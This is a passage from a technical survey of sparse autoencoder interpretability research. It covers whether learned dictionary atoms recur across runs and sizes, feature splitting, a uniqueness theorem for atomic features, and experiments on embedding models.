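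Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example in which some atoms are ambiguous within a subspace. They placed 80 atoms in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane, with 8 atoms active at a time. The atoms in the plane violate the spark condition. As expected, the SAEs recovered the 80 general atoms almost perfectly in every run, but the atoms the SAEs learned for the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

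Different choices of atoms within the plane can't fully explain why only a quarter of the atoms recurred. With four evenly spaced atoms, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.707, which counts as a match. Two runs that each spread a few atoms around the plane would therefore appear to agree, however much they were rotated relative to each other. Many atoms must have pointed partly out of the plane, or each run must have covered only part of it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that every unstable atom in a language model comes from this ambiguity.

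### A useful decomposition or a reproducible one

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not as a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, there are several reasonable ways to divide up the activation space, and each SAE finds one. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss. But training could also get stuck in local optima if there were a single best dictionary, so the results alone don't establish that several dictionaries are equally good.

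There is fairly strong evidence that a decomposition can be useful without being reproducible. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, simple classifiers for known concepts had nearly the same accuracy across the four designs (0.906 to 0.909), although the designs' support overlap ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. On the same model, ConSDL's greater consistency didn't make its codes better for classification. Classifiers using its five most informative atoms scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for a TopK SAE.

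Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is attainable with the right design and settings, and that researchers should report it routinely. If atoms change from run to run, researchers have to name them again for each new SAE, and nobody else can check claims about the circuits they form. Song and colleagues also found that closely matched atoms have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of automatically written descriptions of matched atoms on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

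Both positions fit the data. A similarity of 0.8 is far above chance, so the choice of atoms isn't arbitrary, but many atoms still don't recur. In dictionaries of 12,288 atoms trained on the vision model CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's atoms had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. A claim about a particular atom therefore needs evidence that this atom recurs, not just a high average for the whole dictionary.

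Researchers can also directly select atoms that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near duplicates, and used the 16,384 most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so greater consistency didn't require worse reconstruction. But the further training moved some atoms towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

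## How features change as the dictionary grows

Two runs that differ only in their starting weights have the same number of atoms, m, and the same sparsity level, k. The classical uniqueness theorems also assume both are given. Nobody knows either number for a real network, so researchers train SAEs of several sizes, and the learned atoms change with dictionary size.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a small SAE has one atom for a broad concept, and a larger SAE has several narrower atoms instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023. One atom in a small SAE responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three atoms covered the same text: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary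 text.

Features can split even if a true dictionary exists, because an SAE with too few atoms has to merge or omit some of them. The splitting could stop once the SAE has enough atoms, but Leask and colleagues doubt that it stops at the true dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit is a combination of others), and they argue that SAEs of any size fail to find such a set.

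Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six atoms can represent each coloured shape with two active atoms, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine atoms, one for each coloured shape, needs only one active atom at a time. If every feature always has strength 1, using the single atom gives a lower L1 penalty, as with absorption. In a large SAE, the L1 penalty therefore favours a "blue square" atom over separate "blue" and "square" atoms, even if colours and shapes occur independently.

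The nine atoms fit exactly only because the strengths never vary. An input with "blue" at strength 0.3 and "square" at strength 1 doesn't lie along the "blue square" atom, so no single atom can reconstruct it.

### Moving atoms between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compare SAEs of different sizes with a method they call SAE stitching. They copy an atom and its part of the encoder from a larger SAE into a smaller one, then measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the atom carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call the atom novel. If the error rises, the combined SAE represents the same information twice, and the new atom should replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added to them.

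Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses cosine similarity to sort the atoms. For GPT-2, an atom in the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every atom in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. The remaining atoms are linked to their close matches, and each linked group is swapped as a whole. Adding the novel atoms and then swapping the groups turned an SAE with 768 atoms step by step into one with 12,288.

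Of the 1,536 atoms in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size. Adding these atoms to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. Both SAEs have larger errors on inputs that activate this atom, but the increase is twice as large in the smaller one.

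This is good evidence that the small dictionaries are incomplete, but not that every dictionary is. The error kept falling up to the largest size, 98,304 atoms, but the first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last by only 6%. Size also mattered much more than the random start, since 94% of atoms had a close match in another SAE of the same size.

### Decomposing the atoms

Some atoms in the larger SAEs were close to several atoms in a smaller one, as an atom for "blue square" would be close to atoms for "blue" and "square". To find out how common this is, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the atoms of another SAE. It had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 atoms in a GPT-2 SAE.

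The atom for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 atoms, a language model used the descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms to pick that atom's description out of five. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-atoms also resembled the atoms of ordinary SAEs of similar size, so the large SAE's atoms look like combinations of atoms that a smaller SAE finds directly.

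The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms. By a rough estimate, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5%, so the atoms do share structure. But the other 45% might include a part specific to Einstein. Even if the decomposition were perfect, the network could still have a separate Einstein feature, stored in a direction close to "scientist" because the two should affect later layers in similar ways.

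The sparsity level may also have forced some of the combinations. The GPT-2 SAEs all had the same L1 penalty and averaged 35 to 44 active atoms, although the largest had 128 times as many atoms as the smallest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that too small a k makes mixed atoms optimal. If GPT-2's activations contain far more than 44 features at a time, larger SAEs would learn combinations whether or not atomic features exist.

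Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They add that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### The wide-dictionary limit

Dorrell analyzes an SAE with an L1 penalty and no limit on the number of atoms. Suppose a sample activates two perpendicular atoms with coefficients 3 and 4. The L1 penalty is 7, but the vector they produce has length 5, so a single atom in that vector's direction would give the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 5. A single atom lowers the penalty in this way whenever two atoms with different directions are active together. In the limit, every sample therefore uses one atom, and samples share an atom only if they lie on the same ray from the offset b.

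With one atom per ray, a sample's penalty is proportional to its distance from the offset b. So when λ is very small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples. In one test, Dorrell fitted a 30-atom dictionary to points arranged in a cross. The offset settled at the centre, and only four atoms were ever active, one for each arm.

For larger λ, splitting can stop earlier. Suppose a sample's residual, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, has length r. Adding a new atom in the direction of the residual with a small coefficient ε lowers the squared error by about 2rε and adds λε to the penalty, so it helps only if r is more than λ/2. Once every sample's residual is shorter than λ/2, no extra atom can reduce the loss.

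*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this rule in SAEs with up to 1,024 atoms, trained on a 64-neuron network that had learned three small parity tasks. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off with an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

Real activations rarely share a ray exactly, so the full limit would need about one atom per sample, or 5 × 10⁸ atoms for our example training run. The data would determine these atoms, apart from their order, but they would just be a list of samples, and we would learn nothing from them about the network's features. Atoms can therefore be unique under a given objective without being meaningful.

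The argument depends on the L1 penalty. Using one atom instead of k does not lower a TopK SAE's loss, so training does not favor merging features that the SAE can already represent separately.

### A theorem with m and k left open

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that atomic features exist. They start from the exact model x = Dz, with non-negative k-sparse codes and m unit-length atoms. They also require the lower half of the restricted isometry property: for some fixed γ > 0, ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries. This implies the spark condition.

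Now suppose a rival dictionary D′ has m′ atoms, uses at most k′ at a time, meets the same kind of condition for its own k′, and reproduces every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues call the rival efficient if any one of the following holds:

- m′ = m and k′ = k;
- k′ is less than k;
- m′ is less than m and k′ is less than 2k.

They prove that every efficient alternative to D is D with its atoms reordered. So no exact dictionary has a smaller k than D, and any exact dictionary with fewer atoms than D must use at least 2k of them on some input. Hillar and Sommer's theorem, by contrast, compares D only with dictionaries that have the same m and k.

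For almost every dictionary, Peng and colleagues also prove that a rival with more than d atoms needs

k′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(m − m′)/m.

With d = 768 and m = 4,096, a rival with 20% fewer atoms would need at least 155 active atoms instead of 40.

The theorem assumes that the codes are rich, meaning that for every set of k atoms, the codes that use exactly those atoms don't fit into any finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces. For k = 2, this means that every pair of atoms occurs together, with infinitely many ratios between their coefficients. The coloured shapes with fixed strengths violate this, which is why the nine-atom dictionary can have a smaller k than the six-atom one. No finite dataset is rich when k is 2 or more, because finitely many codes lie on finitely many lines. The theorem therefore describes an idealized set of inputs, and doesn't reduce the enormous sample counts of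 the earlier theorems.

### The matching argument

The proof first uses richness to show that every set of k true atoms lies in the span of some k′ rival atoms. The rival has only finitely many supports, so they can cover all the samples from one true support only if the span of a single rival support contains the true support's whole subspace. A k-dimensional space needs at least k vectors to span it, so k′ can't be less than k. If m′ = m and k′ = k, the spans match exactly, and intersecting them gives the individual atoms, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

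The hard case is a rival with k′ below 2k, which Peng and colleagues show can't have fewer than m atoms. They link each true atom to the rival atoms that reconstruct it, and then establish two facts about small groups:

- Any group of up to 2k true atoms has links to at least as many rival atoms, because the true atoms are linearly independent and the linked atoms span them.
- Any group of up to k true atoms has links to at most 2k − 1 rival atoms, because one rival support covers the whole group.

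By Hall's theorem, each true atom can be matched with a different rival atom if every group of true atoms is linked to at least as many rival atoms as it has members. Suppose some group breaks this rule, and take a smallest such group. By the first fact, it has more than 2k members. Because no smaller group breaks the rule, its members can be joined into a tree in which each edge stands for a different rival atom linked to both ends.

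This tree has a subtree with 2k edges, and so 2k + 1 members. We can colour the members black and white so that every edge joins a black member to a white one. One colour then has at most k members, and every edge touches a member of that colour. Those k or fewer atoms are therefore linked to 2k different rival atoms, which contradicts the second fact. So every true atom has its own partner, and m′ is at least m.

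Researchers usually train a large SAE to get more atoms than a small one has. If a larger rival dictionary has k′ = k and meets the spark condition, the intersection argument still works, and the rival must contain every true atom. But a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" has three linearly dependent atoms, so it fails the spark condition for every k above 1. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption one kind of dictionary that worries Leask and colleagues.

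### Why small dictionaries might find common atoms

An SAE with too few atoms can't reconstruct everything, so Peng and colleagues need a separate result for it, which they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m′) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m′ most common ones. If an SAE with m′ atoms uses the true k and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom with

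pᵢ ≥ C·T(m′),

where C doesn't depend on m or m′. Recovery means that some learned atom has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs.

A dictionary that keeps the m′ most common atoms and drops the rest has an average squared error of at most k·T(m′). A dictionary that gets a common atom i wrong has an error of at least a constant times pᵢ. If pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m′), the second error is larger, so a dictionary with a low loss must get atom i right.

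The proof must rule out a patchwork in which many learned supports each fit a small region of one true support's span. Under the isometry condition, good codes change only slightly between nearby points. The proof starts with a ball of points in the span. Each step shrinks the ball and gives one more atom that is active throughout it, so k steps give all k atoms of a single learned support. Intersecting such supports then isolates the individual atoms.

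Every sample must also have exactly k active atoms, and their coefficients must have a probability density bounded above and below. For every pair of atoms, each must be absent from at least a fixed share of the samples that contain the other.

If the frequencies fall off as 1/i², the principle guarantees only about √m′ atoms, or 64 for an SAE with 4,096 atoms, before dividing by a further, enormous constant. For k = 32, the published proof requires C to be above 10³⁰⁰⁰, even with the most favourable value of γ. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the bound guarantees, so the theorem is best used to explain the pattern, not to predict how many atoms an SAE will find.

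Peng and colleagues extend the principle to families with one parent atom and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE then has atoms that respond to the parent and to each child, but the children's directions stay ambiguous in the same way as the "poodle" atom's.

This seems to contradict Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't contain an atom that is active only when another is. But that proof is for an L1 penalty, which absorption reduces. The recovery principle has no such penalty, and it assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary freely, so one combined atom can't replace both.

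### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million texts, raising k from 32 for the smallest SAEs to 128 for the largest.

The first prediction was that many atoms in a small SAE would persist, meaning they would have a match in every larger one. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and no two atoms could share a partner. The table shows the fraction of atoms that persisted, first with the original k and then with k = 128 in the smaller SAE.

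| Atoms in the smaller SAE | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The headline figure of about 70% is the highest among these dictionary sizes. It is still impressive, because even two Gemini runs of the same size don't match completely. For the 32,768-atom SAE, the share of atoms that persisted in both larger SAEs was only 6 percentage points below the share that recurred with a new seed. But the 2,974 persistent atoms from the 4,096-atom Gemini SAE correspond to only about 2% of the largest dictionary.

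The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of training sets, compared with at most 15% for principal components. However, eight of the ten pairs shared source datasets, which makes matches more likely. Principal components are also a weak comparison, because they aren't sparse and can change a lot when the data change a little.

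Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction on labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. For each category, they chose the single atom that best detected it, then measured its accuracy on held-out examples. Average accuracy was highest with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 atoms at every level of every hierarchy, including the broad parent categories.

Some parent atoms disappeared as the dictionary grew, then came back at larger sizes. In the Gemini SAE with 512 atoms, the atom for words starting with "a" responded to 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 atoms, this fell to 24%, and a separate atom covered most of the "ab" words. With 131,072 atoms, the best atom for "a" responded to 95% of the "ab" words, and the dictionary also had atoms for the two-letter beginnings.

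Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing the learned atoms to molecules. Suppose "pet" always occurs with either "cat" or "dog". With one atom, the SAE learns a mixture of all three features. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no atom responds to all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately. But if all the strengths equal 1, the two mixtures reconstruct everything, and a third atom would not help. The SAE learns a separate atom for "pet" only if the strength of "pet" varies separately from those of "cat" and "dog", or if something else makes the mixtures inadequate.

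The parent's return also coincided with a larger k. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs k = 128, the parent no longer disappeared, so the experiment doesn't show that width alone makes parents return. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from too small a k, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

However, raising k also lowered persistence in five of the six comparisons in the table. If 128 is closer to the true number of active features, we would expect persistence to rise under the recovery principle.

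### What rival explanations predict

Both sides expect larger SAEs to contain new atoms, so the novel atoms in GPT-2 don't settle their disagreement, which is about what happens to the old ones. Peng and colleagues found that common atoms were more likely to persist, especially in SAEs with 16,384 atoms or more. If SAEs just kept splitting atoms, we would expect the most common ones to split first, since splitting those saves the most. Endless splitting also makes it hard to explain why broad parent atoms return.

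The texts may also fall into dense clusters, and every SAE may learn an atom for each of the largest clusters. Common atoms would then persist across dictionary sizes and training sets even if the model had no atomic features. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with k-means, a standard clustering method. They found that all the k-means clusters became smaller as their number grew, while large SAEs kept about as many common atoms as small ones. They acknowledge that m and k partly force this difference, since k-means assigns each text to only one cluster. They didn't test whether the cluster centres persist, which would have been a more direct comparison.

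Matches between the two models have the same weakness. At 131,072 atoms, about 11,000 Gemini atoms had a Nemotron counterpart whose activity on the same texts correlated at 0.7 or more. Either shared features or shared topics in the texts would explain these correlations.

The strongest evidence against atoms remaining combinations as the dictionary grows is that the Gemini atoms for words starting with "a" point in less similar directions in the larger dictionary. The median cosine between pairs of these atoms fell from 0.144 with 32,768 atoms to 0.008 with 131,072. If the larger SAE were still learning combinations such as "a plus ab" and "a plus ap", the shared part would keep these atoms similar. A meta-SAE trained on the larger dictionary would show whether its other atoms are still combinations.

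It is unclear how much of this applies to the activations studied in most SAE research. An embedding summarises a finished text, whereas the residual stream has a vector for every token, which later layers process further. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that widening the dictionary affects Pythia-160M and GPT-2 differently. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. To separate the two accounts, that test would have to vary m and k independently, because the GPT-2 experiments enlarged the dictionary at a nearly constant k and most of the embedding experiments increased m and k together.
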